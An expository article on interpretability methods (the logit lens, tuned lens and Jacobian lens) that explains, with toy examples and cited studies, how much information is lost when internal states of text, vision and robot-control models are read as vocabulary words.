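# The limits of reading image, audio and action representations as words

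## How a model's internal states are read as words

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Between input and output it computes long lists of numbers, called internal states, and interpretability researchers try to find out what they encode. One popular method describes a state by the words in the model's vocabulary that lie nearest to it. Researchers devised this method for models that read and write text, but they now also use it on models that take in images or sound, or that move robots. The states of these models may encode a texture, a tone of voice or the angle of a gripper. A few words may not be enough to describe such a state, and the words the method produces may not be reliable.

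### From text to numbers and back

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, mostly words and pieces of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the vector of every token in its input. In the smallest GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers.

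The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in that model. A layer has two parts. Its attention block moves information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

new h = h + attention update + feed-forward update

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers read from and write to, and that does no processing itself. An activation is the vector the model holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. A ten-token sentence in a 12-layer model therefore gives 120 activations to inspect, one after each layer at each position.

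After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation h to a standard size, written norm(h). The unembedding matrix, W_U, then turns the rescaled activation into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each logit is the inner product of the rescaled activation and that token's vector in W_U, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

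### How images, sound and actions get in and out

An image enters a vision-language model (VLM) without passing through the vocabulary. A separate network called a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a connector converts those into vectors of the width that the language model expects. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps in LLaVA 1.5, a popular open model. The system crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. The encoder, CLIP, produces a vector for each patch, the connector converts all 576, and the language model receives them together with the embeddings of the user's text.

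Each converted vector is called a visual token, although it is not a vocabulary item. A text token's input vector must be a row of the embedding matrix, but a visual token can be any vector in the same space.

The connector can be as simple as a single linear layer. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) trained one between an image encoder and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, while keeping both models frozen. The resulting captions and answers were competitive with those of models whose training also adjusted the encoder and the language model. This suggests that vectors can lead a language model to the right words even when they correspond to no word themselves. The results depended on the encoder. With CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, GPT-J could usually name what was in the picture. With BEIT, which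 was trained without language, GPT-J picked up coarse visual properties but had trouble with the exact category, so it might get an animal's size right but its species wrong.

Sound enters the model in much the same way. An audio encoder produces vectors for short slices of a recording, and a connector converts them into a form the language model can take as input.

A language model has to be adapted to output anything other than text. One way is to add tokens to its vocabulary. *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (2023) describes a model with special image tokens, which are appended to each caption during training. A small extra network maps the language model's output at those tokens into the input space of an image generator such as Stable Diffusion. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) control robots. Some reserve tokens for actions, with each token standing for a small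 range of movement. Others bypass W_U and pass activations to a separate output module that computes the motor commands. Both designs make it harder to read the model's internal state as words. A reserved token's label doesn't describe the movement it stands for, and a model with a separate output module doesn't need to express the movement through W_U.

### Two ways of finding the nearest word

A model normally applies the unembedding step once, at the end. The logit lens applies it early, to the activation h of any layer:

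logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The reader then looks at the highest-scoring tokens. According to *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, this shows which token the model would produce if the later layers added nothing. *J-Space* tries the method on Gemma 3, a small open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue sensibly, the model has to connect webs to spiders and spiders to legs. The lower layers give vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. "Spider" is interesting because it isn't in the prompt and would make a poor next word.

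A method related to the logit lens compares h with word vectors from the input embedding matrix instead. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) calls this method EmbeddingLens and compares it with the logit lens. Both methods score every token in the vocabulary against h and return the top few as a description. EmbeddingLens scores tokens by cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so its scores depend only on the vectors' directions, whereas logit lens scores also depend on their lengths.

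A toy example shows how much this can matter. Each activation has two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model uses the same word vectors at input and output. The example leaves out normalisation and uses the activation h = (2, 1).

| Token | Word vector | Inner product with h | Cosine with h |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.89 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | 0.98 |
| the | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |

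"The" has the largest inner product with h, and softmax gives it about 55% of the probability, against 25% for "dog" and 20% for "cat". "Dog" has the highest cosine similarity. The activation is the same in both columns, but the rankings differ because the vector for "the" is about 1.4 times as long as the others, while the vector for "dog" points most nearly in the direction of h. Rescaling h would not change the inner-product ranking, because it multiplies all three inner products by the same factor. "The nearest word" therefore has no definite meaning unless the measure is specified.

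In many real models the word vectors differ as well. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, but many models use two, and Elhage and colleagues warn against treating unembedding as the reverse of embedding. They start with a model that has no layers and can predict the next token only from the current one. At best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, so embedding "Barack" and unembedding the result should favour "Obama". Larger models keep a trace of this direct path. An early activation at the word "Barack" might therefore read as "Barack" through the embeddings and lean toward "Obama" through W_U. Both readings would be correct, since the first identifies the current token and the second predicts the next one.

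### The assumption of shared coordinates

Both readouts assume that an intermediate activation uses the same coordinates as the vocabulary vectors. If the unembedding matrix maps a direction to "dog", that direction also has to represent "dog" halfway through the model's layers.

Suppose that in the toy case an early layer stores the content of h turned clockwise by a quarter turn, as (1, −2), and a later layer turns it back. The model loses no information and its output stays the same. But the inner products at the early layer are 1 for "cat", −0.4 for "dog" and −1 for "the", so "cat" ranks first by either measure. Someone reading that layer would get a real English word, but it would be the wrong one.

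It is reasonable to expect the assumption to hold roughly because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, layers add to the residual stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there unless another layer removes it. But they also found that in wide models, the embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions. This leaves most of the space free for layers to pass information to one another, and that information need not be readable as words.

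In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name this dependence on shared coordinates as the method's main limitation. They expect it to cause the most trouble inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, and in models whose representations rotate substantially from layer to layer. The Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the logit lens gives uninterpretable results in earlier layers that do contain meaningful information. Two later methods, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, insert a correction for each layer before W_U.

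### From reading activations to reading weights

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, applying it to GPT-2. The method is attractive because it needs no labelled data or training, and anyone with access to a model's weights can run it in minutes.

Researchers soon applied the same method to the model's weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated each feed-forward block as a store of paired vectors. A "key" responds to some pattern in the input, and its "value" is the vector that the block then adds to the residual stream. They multiplied the values of a 16-layer model by its output embeddings, then compared each value's top token with the word that followed in the text that most strongly activated the matching key. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer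 11 the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, compared with the 0.0004% expected from a random guess. The researchers note that the conversion "naïvely" assumes one embedding space for all layers, and suggest that the lower layers may not share it.

Matching one exact word is a strict test, though. In the follow-up paper *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) gave graduate students the top 30 tokens for each value vector and asked them to find any pattern that covered at least four tokens. For example, the top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". The annotators could fit 37% of the top tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 55.1% in the 16-layer model.

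The same exercise on random vectors gave figures of 16% and 22.7%. The gap is wide enough to show that value vectors carry real structure, but readers will still find a theme in roughly a fifth of the words that noise produces. Intervention gave better evidence, since turning up just 10 value vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the reading to every weight matrix in the model, including attention. Multiplying an attention matrix by the embeddings on both sides gives a table with a row and a column for each vocabulary token, where each entry shows how strongly one token attends to another. As a test, they used the vocabulary to transfer the weights of a trained sentiment classifier to a model that had never learned the task. In 30% of cases, the resulting model reached 70% accuracy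 on film reviews with no further training. This success rate is modest, but it would be hard to explain if the vocabulary were an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

### Why the method looked unlikely to work outside text

All of this work concerned models that read and predict words. At a text position, the model has to predict the next token, so training pushes the final activation to be readable through W_U. Training does not push visual tokens to be readable in this way. In the standard recipe that Krojer and colleagues describe, training on image-caption pairs counts only the errors on the caption, so the connector can produce any vectors that lead to good captions.

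Experiments with continuous prompts also showed directly that the words nearest to free vectors of this kind can misrepresent what the vectors do. A continuous prompt is a short run of vectors placed alongside the input and tuned until a frozen language model performs some task. Like visual tokens, these vectors need not match any vocabulary item. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tuned such prompts for five classification tasks while also pulling each prompt toward the embeddings of one of 62 unrelated texts, such as the instructions for a different task. On film-review sentiment, average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the words nearest to the prompt vectors reproduced the unrelated text almost perfectly, with an overlap score of 98 out of 100.

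The team went looking for such mismatches and found that a vector's nearest words can badly misrepresent what it does, so we can't assume that the nearest word is the meaning. They didn't show that an ordinary connector, which nobody has pushed toward a misleading text, produces vectors like these. Their method also worked much less well on prompts of only four tokens.

Neo and colleagues also expected that visual tokens would not decode into meaningful words. Earlier work had found that connector outputs have no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary, and they pointed to a "modality gap" between the representations of images and text. LLaVA's training was another reason for doubt, since it consisted of conversations about images, with no stage of plain next-token prediction on image-text pairs. But when they applied the logit lens to LLaVA, they found that visual tokens moved toward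 words for what was in the image as they passed through the layers.

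## What a short list of words can and cannot carry

Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA's visual tokens drift toward words describing the picture by looking at the highest-scoring words at each position. The full list at each position has a score for every token in the vocabulary, but almost nobody reads the rest of it. Computing all the scores is a projection, and keeping only the highest few is a truncation, which causes most of the information loss.

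### What the full list of scores preserves

In the earlier toy example, the activation h = (2, 1) scored 2 for "cat", 2.2 for "dog" and 3 for "the". Someone who has only these three scores and the word vectors can recover h exactly. Let the unknown activation be (x, y). The score for "cat" is x, so x = 2. The score for "the" is x + y, so y = 1. The score for "dog" is 0.8x + 0.6y, which comes to 2.2 as expected and adds no new information.

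The top word alone gives very little information about the activation. "The" ranks first whenever y is positive and x is greater than −2y, which covers a wedge of about 153 degrees. The activation (−1, 1) lies in this wedge, although it points more than 100 degrees away from (2, 1). Its scores are 0 for "the", −0.2 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". The full ranking is therefore the same as for (2, 1), and only the sizes of the scores distinguish the two activations.

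Real vocabularies have many more tokens than activations have dimensions. LLaMa2 7B, one of the models studied in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024), has 32,000 tokens and activations of 4,096 numbers. If its unembedding matrix has full rank, moving the rescaled activation in any direction changes at least one token's score. A suitable set of 4,096 scores then determines the rescaled activation exactly, and therefore the other 27,904 scores.

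Two small losses remain even with the full list. Normalisation discards the length of h, so (4, 2) and (2, 1) would give the same list. Softmax discards any amount added equally to every score. This second loss doesn't matter in the toy case, because the probabilities still give the differences between scores. "The" scores 1 higher than "cat", which gives y = 1, and "dog" scores 0.2 higher than "cat", which then gives x = 2. Softmax loses information about a direction only if moving along it raises all the scores by the same amount.

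Zhang and colleagues recommend treating a vocabulary readout as an approximation of what the final layer could decode linearly. The full list is nearly perfect by that standard, but it is useless to a human reader because it only re-expresses the activation's 4,096 numbers as 32,000. Making the readout readable requires discarding most of the list.

The vocabulary vectors are overcomplete, meaning that there are more of them than dimensions, so they can be combined in many ways to build the same activation. A basis, by contrast, allows only one way to build each vector. In the toy case, (2, 1) is one "cat" plus one "the", but it is also 1.67 "dog" plus 0.67 "cat". The second combination doesn't include "the", even though "the" has the highest score. Whether the activation "contains" the word "the" therefore depends on the rule used to choose among the combinations.

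Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses its Jacobian lens to pick a small set of lens vectors, typically no more than 25 and none with a negative weight, whose weighted sum best approximates the activation. Even the best such sums leave most of the activation's variance unexplained. This method gives a different and usually less redundant set of words than taking the top of the ranking. The paper also uses the score of a single chosen token to test for one concept. A researcher who cares about "dog" can follow its score even while 400 other tokens rank above it, but has to know in advance which word to look for.

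### Directions that barely move the scores

Full rank guarantees that a change in any direction changes some score, but the change may be very small. For example, a third number in the toy activations might affect only the score for "cat", with a weight of 0.01. The activations (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −3) would then score 2.03 and 1.97 for "cat" and have the same scores for the other two words. A reader could recover the third number from the exact scores, but not from scores rounded to one decimal place or from the ranking.

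Cancedda looked for such directions in LLaMa2 by computing the singular values of its unembedding matrix. Each singular value measures how much the scores change overall after a step of fixed size along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The direction with by far the largest effect mostly tracks how common a token is, which has little to do with what a text is about.

Cancedda took the 5% of directions that affect next-word predictions least (256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model) and named the information stored there "dark signals", after dark matter. Cancedda initially guessed that a model might use these directions to keep track of long-range facts about a text without disturbing those predictions. A logit lens would reveal almost none of these facts.

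The experiments pointed to a more mundane use in handling surplus attention. An attention block has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the positions up to the current one, even when none of them holds relevant information. Models learn to put the surplus on the marker at the start of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Whatever the block copies from there should disturb the next prediction as little as possible. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward block at layer 3 writes a very large and almost entirely dark vector at that first position, where it stays until the last few layers erase it.

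The model depends heavily on this vector. Cancedda gave the model a prompt about viewing grizzly bears in Alaska and removed some of the activation right after layer 3. Removing the dark directions made the model produce strings of stray letters and numbers, while removing the same share of randomly chosen directions made it repeat one grammatical question. When Cancedda kept the dark 5% and removed other weakly read directions, the model wrote sensible sentences about grizzly bears. Removing a quarter of all directions this way after layer 12 raised the model's average prediction loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

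A logit lens at the first position would therefore show almost nothing of a vector that the model needs to write coherent text. But the dark directions don't seem to hold much hidden meaning. In another test, Cancedda swapped dark signals between different texts at every position except the first, which is identical in all texts. The sharp penalty for disturbing the dark band disappeared, but it returned when the filter changed only the first position. Some later tokens that attract a lot of attention also have unusually strong dark signals, and Cancedda could not establish why.

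All of these tests used LLaMa2 models on English text and computer code. They don't rule out that a vision-language model might keep visual detail in directions that barely affect the output of W_U.

### Counting the bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of 32,000 tokens takes log₂(32,000), or about 15 bits, so that is the most a single top word can carry. The table compares this with the memory needed to store activations, each made up of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits. The count of 576 image positions is for LLaVA 1.5.

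| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| One top word | at most 15 |
| Five top words, in order | at most 75 |
| One top word at each of 576 image positions | at most about 8,600 |
| Storage for one activation | 65,536 |
| Storage for 576 activations | about 37.7 million |

The two kinds of figure measure different things, so the apparently enormous gap between them can mislead. The figures for words are upper limits on information. A top word carries 15 bits only if every token is equally likely to come first. If one word came first half the time and the others shared the remaining half equally, the figure would fall to about 8.5 bits.

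The storage figures are also upper limits, but much looser ones. Before the first layer, the activation at a text position is one of the 32,000 rows of the embedding matrix. It takes up 65,536 bits of memory but carries at most 15 bits of information, so a single word can describe it completely. Later layers add information from earlier in the text, but a deterministic model can't put more information into an activation than its input contains.

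Visual tokens are computed from image patches, not picked from a list of 32,000 possibilities. The CLIP encoder that Krojer and colleagues used works on patches of 14 by 14 pixels. With three colour values per pixel and 8 bits per value, one patch takes 4,704 bits to store. This is again a storage size, and the patch usually holds much less information because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so similar. However, the encoder also mixes in information from the rest of the image. The information content of a visual token is therefore hard to determine, but there is no reason to expect it to fit in 15 bits.

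A theory of why people struggle to put experience into words offers a more careful way to state the loss. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, define the richness of a state as its entropy H, the average number of bits needed to specify it given how likely each possible state is. Ineffability is then the entropy that remains once the description is known. For an activation h and the words W that a readout returns:

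H(h | W) = H(h) − I(h; W)

I(h; W) is the information h and W share. The readout computes W from h with no randomness, so I(h; W) equals the entropy of W. For a single top word, that entropy is at most 15 bits, so the word leaves at least H(h) − 15 bits unspecified.

Ji and colleagues apply this to a chain that runs from a conscious experience, through working memory, to a spoken sentence. They rely mainly on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no later step in such a chain can restore information that an earlier step lost. Someone who reports having seen "a fat cat" leaves out its colour, its pose and the room around it, and nobody can work these out from the sentence with certainty. To suggest the scale of the loss, they compare n characters from a 256-character alphabet, which take at most 8n bits, with the up to about 100 billion neurons that determine the state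 of a brain. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between words and memory, because a count of neurons doesn't measure information.

The theorem also applies to vocabulary readouts. A logit lens computes its words from the activation alone, so the words can't hold more information about the image than the activation does. Ji and colleagues restrict their mathematics to discrete variables, and the numbers in a computer are discrete. Their theory of brains transfers less easily. They trace much of the loss to attractors, stable patterns of neural activity into which many different states settle before a person speaks. A logit lens has no such stage, although truncation has a similar effect when it turns every activation in a 153-degree wedge into "the".

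Even where the argument applies, it doesn't give a figure for the loss, because nobody knows H(h) for a real model. It also doesn't show whether the loss is serious. The missing bits might be the last binary digits of each number, which may make no difference to the model, or they might encode the colour of a traffic light.

Entropy doesn't measure meaning, either. Ji and colleagues imagine that Bob almost always thinks of Beethoven when Alice talks about tennis. This scores as good communication on the entropy measure, because Bob's thought reliably identifies Alice's. Similarly, a readout that returned "Tuesday" for dogs and for nothing else would lose no information about whether a dog was present, but would mislead anyone who took the word at face value. For communication between people, Ji and colleagues prefer a measure based on the length of the shortest program that could rebuild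 one state from the other.

### An angle, a pairing, a name and a texture

A short list of words often has enough capacity in principle. Telling 180 whole-degree angles apart, for example, takes only 7.5 bits, half of what one word could carry. But the readout can use only the tokens in the vocabulary, and it is limited by the directions in which their vectors point.

Suppose a model stores the tilt θ of a line in an image as (cos θ, sin θ), and the vocabulary has three relevant words: "flat" at (1, 0), "upright" at (0, 1) and "tilted" halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71). The scores for two slightly different lines are:

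| Tilt | "flat" | "tilted" | "upright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37° | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 41° | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Both lines read as "tilted", as does every line between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. The full ranking of words is also the same for both lines. The scores differ, though, so a probe (a small model trained on activations to recover one chosen property) could learn to return the angle.

Number words can help when the model is working with a number. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, the model didn't write down the count, but "forty" appeared in the Jacobian lens at intermediate layers, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Someone who didn't know the answer would learn from this list only that the line had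 roughly forty characters.

Pairings are harder to read than quantities. A readout of "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" would be correct both for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere and for a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. Four words can carry about 60 bits, and distinguishing the two pictures takes only one, but no token in the list means "the first colour goes with the first shape". If the model only added the four word vectors together, the two activations would be identical and no method could separate them. If it also stored the pairing along another direction, the same four words could still rank highest for both pictures.

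Images partly avoid this problem because each patch has its own visual token. If the tokens on the cube are read as "red" and "cube", and those on the sphere as "blue" and "sphere", their positions show which colour goes with which shape. This works less well when the objects overlap or when attention has mixed information between patches. It doesn't work for a single activation that summarises the whole scene, such as one at the end of the user's question.

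The Anthropic researchers acknowledge the same limit in their own method. They write that a Jacobian lens readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present, but not how the model has bound them together. They think it plausible that models organise such concepts into relations and roles that a flat collection of words can't show, but they don't claim to have found such a structure.

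The pairing problem also occurs within a single concept when its name is longer than one token. The Jacobian lens has one vector for each token, so it can name only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realise that the two belong together. This is easy for someone who already suspects an attack, but less easy with "hot" and "dog", which might refer to the food or to a dog that is hot. Some tokens aren't words. In one of the study's examples, the top token in the final layers is "edly" because the model is halfway through writing "crookedly".

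The researchers suspect that this limit explains some of their failed experiments. They tried to change a model's answer by swapping one concept's lens vector for another's, and most of the failures came when the original concept's vector had not been strongly active, possibly because the model was representing the concept along a direction that matched no single token. The researchers also propose methods for deriving vectors for whole phrases, and they think these methods can be improved.

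Some properties have no common name, whether one word or several. People who have touched a particular stone may know its surface well but have no better words for it than "rough" or "grey". Several approximate words can narrow the possibilities, and a longer description can narrow them further, but a list of top tokens can contain only tokens already in the vocabulary.

A property can also be missing from the list even when there is a common word for it. The Anthropic researchers showed Claude the same passage after two different questions. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens as it read the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model must have been sensitive to the grammar in both cases, so a word's absence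 from the list is weak evidence that the model isn't using the property.

The researchers could not make sense of the top tokens at some positions and layers. They don't know whether these readouts are noise from the method, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise. The list doesn't help to decide, because it always contains top-scoring tokens, even when no word exists for the property being represented.

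## Lenses that correct for depth: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

A list of top tokens can be unreadable because it was read from too early a layer, not only because a word is missing. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) ran the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Their tuned lens and the later Jacobian lens both correct for this with a matrix for each layer. They get that matrix in different ways, so the tuned lens tends to show what the model is about to output, and the Jacobian lens tends to show what it is working on.

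### Why early layers read badly

By the time an activation reaches W_U, every remaining layer has added its update:

final h = h at layer ℓ + sum of the updates from the layers after ℓ

The logit lens drops the sum of the later layers' updates. This would do little harm if those updates averaged zero over many texts, but nothing in training makes them do so. If the later layers add nearly the same vector for every input, training has fitted W_U to activations that include that vector, while the logit lens applies W_U to activations that lack it.

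Outlier dimensions are another problem. In Pythia 12B, another open model, Belrose and colleagues found two that appear at layer 4 and vary so much that they dominate the statistics of the activations. A readout that depends on either one can be badly wrong at layers that lack it. Even without the outliers, the covariance of the activations (the pattern of which numbers rise and fall together) drifts steadily with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer. This is a real example of what the toy layer did when it stored (2, 1) as (1, −2).

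The logit lens's errors don't cancel out over many texts. The researchers compared the average probability the logit lens gives each token with the average the model itself gives it. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. By the same measure, the outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differ by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

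### The tuned lens: fitting each layer to the final prediction

The tuned lens gives each layer a square matrix A and a vector b:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

The vector b stands in for the average of the missing updates, and A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. In the toy case, A would learn the quarter turn that takes (1, −2) back to (2, 1), which would put the words in the right order.

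Training needs no labels. A starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The researchers run ordinary text through the frozen model and adjust A and b to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities at each position and the model's final probabilities. They could train the lenses for every layer of a model in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs, using 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

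The fitted lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens, with far less bias, and it works on models where the logit lens fails. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether it relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed those directions from the model's activations. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. Because the search began from the lens, it gives much less evidence about directions that the model uses and the lens ignores.

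*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the now usual account of these results, which is that early activations aren't yet in the output format, and translating them with the tuned lens shows that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. But because the tuned lens is trained to predict the output, it may instead be predicting the answer from early clues, before the model has computed it.

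The tuned lens has not transferred well to images. Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses on visual tokens in four pairings of language model and image encoder. The tuned lenses beat the logit lens in only one pairing, by 1.8 percentage points.

### The Jacobian lens: averaging the effect of a nudge

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026). Its matrix is computed from the model's derivatives, without training.

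Take the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Nudge one of its numbers slightly, let the rest of the model run, and record how every number in the final-layer activation moves, at position t and at each later position. Doing this for every number in the activation gives a table of responses called a Jacobian matrix. The researchers compute it by backpropagation, with no actual nudging, for about 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, and then average:

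J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and continue as usual:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens. In the toy case, J_ℓ is the same quarter turn that the tuned lens learns. The matrix needs to be computed only once per model, and in the study's tests, averaging over 10 prompts was enough to beat the other two lenses.

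A token's J-lens vector is its row of W_U J_ℓ. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), this vector is the direction in which a small change raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts. The paper also applies the method to vision and video models.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general readiness to say a word, and whatever that prompt happens to do with the concept. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what survives the average. The strength of a direction in J_ℓ is a product of three factors:

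strength = average size of the response × consistency across later positions × consistency across contexts

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. If a direction pushes the final activation one way in half of all contexts and equally hard the opposite way in the rest, its consistency across contexts is zero, so the lens doesn't show it, however much the model depends on it. The team tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to track hidden variables whose consistency the team could adjust. In nearly every run, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order. The team hasn't yet tested these predictions on a full-sized language model.

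### Skipping ahead to the answer

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on prompts with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the input nor the output. One prompt requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in lower layers it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" ranks lower in its list, if it appears at all.

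They repeated this on six sets of prompts, counting how often each lens ranked the intermediate concept near the top. The J-lens did best on all six, though its margin over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost none of the intermediate concepts on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On the two-step factual questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses.

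These tests suit the J-lens. For predicting the model's next token, the order nearly reverses. The tuned lens, which was trained for this, is best at every depth, and the J-lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. But seeing "red" early reveals little about how the model got to it.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens's matrix A is close to the identity in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Its advantage over the logit lens there came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about the text being processed. This weakens the usual account of early facts, at least for the first third of this model. J-lens readouts at those depths are mostly noise as well. The researchers don't know whether early layers hold nothing in a verbal format or the average Jacobian is too crude over so many layers.

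### Why a derivative differs from a fit

A fitted map can read out a concept that the model computes only in later layers. Suppose an early activation holds a number s, which is 1 when the text implies a spider and 0 otherwise. Later layers leave s in place and write a second number, e, for "eight", which jumps from 0 to 1 when s passes 0.5. In the training texts s and e always agree, so a fitted map associates s = 1 with both "spider" and "eight". A tuned lens would favour "eight", since it is trained to match the model's final output. But a slight change to s, from either 0 or 1, changes the final value of s by the same amount and leaves e unchanged, so the derivative links s only with "spider".

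The two lenses don't always differ. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses Stein's theorem to show that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best least-squares fit. If s in the example follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the jump is smoothed very slightly, some texts now fall right at the threshold, where a small change in s has a huge effect on e. The average derivative and the fitted slope are then both about 0.80, so the J-lens would read "eight" too.

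Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few numbers orders of magnitude larger than the rest. That is probably why the two lenses behave so differently in practice, but it also means that researchers have to measure the J-lens's advantage in each model. The Anthropic study's "template lens", a variant for words longer than one token, uses a fitted direction that the researchers motivate with the same theorem. It can show "photosynthesis" where the J-lens shows only "phot", but it too sometimes skips to the answer in early layers.

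A plausible reason that directions defined by output words match what a model uses internally is that the model retrieves facts before it needs them. A model tends to retrieve "basketball" at the name "Michael Jordan", even if the text never asks for his sport. Many computations might use that fact later, so it is efficient to keep it in one consistent direction that all of them can read. In some texts the model does go on to say "basketball", and there the derivative of the later outputs identifies that direction. "Basketball" would be a poor guess for the next token after the name, which helps explain why counting effects on later positions improves on the logit lens.

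The same account suggests that the J-lens should work poorly for concepts that only one specialised computation uses, because the model need not store them in a shared direction. It should also work poorly for the many concepts that have no single token, and averaging adds noise even to those that do. The noise should harm interventions more than reading, because removing a slightly wrong direction leaves part of the concept behind and disturbs something else.

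The swaps described earlier failed more often for some types of words than for others. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for related facts, such as a country's capital, a swap changed the answer to match in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. A J-lens readout is therefore a good source of guesses about what a model is computing, but each guess needs a separate test.

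### What the J-space leaves out

The J-space is the set of activations that exactly equal a sum of a few lens vectors with non-negative weights, as described earlier. The number of vectors has to be limited because with enough of them one could build any activation. With a limit of one, the toy J-space is three rays, along "cat", "dog" and "the". The activation (2, 1) lies on none of them, but the "dog" ray is closest and accounts for 97% of the activation's squared length.

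In Sonnet 4.5, with thousands of dimensions, the match is far worse. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of activation variance (how much the activations vary overall), after subtracting what the same number of random directions would account for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as "less than a tenth" of the model's internal activity.

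The figure is similar for single concepts. To get a vector for each concept, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into its J-space component, built from 16 lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space component held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

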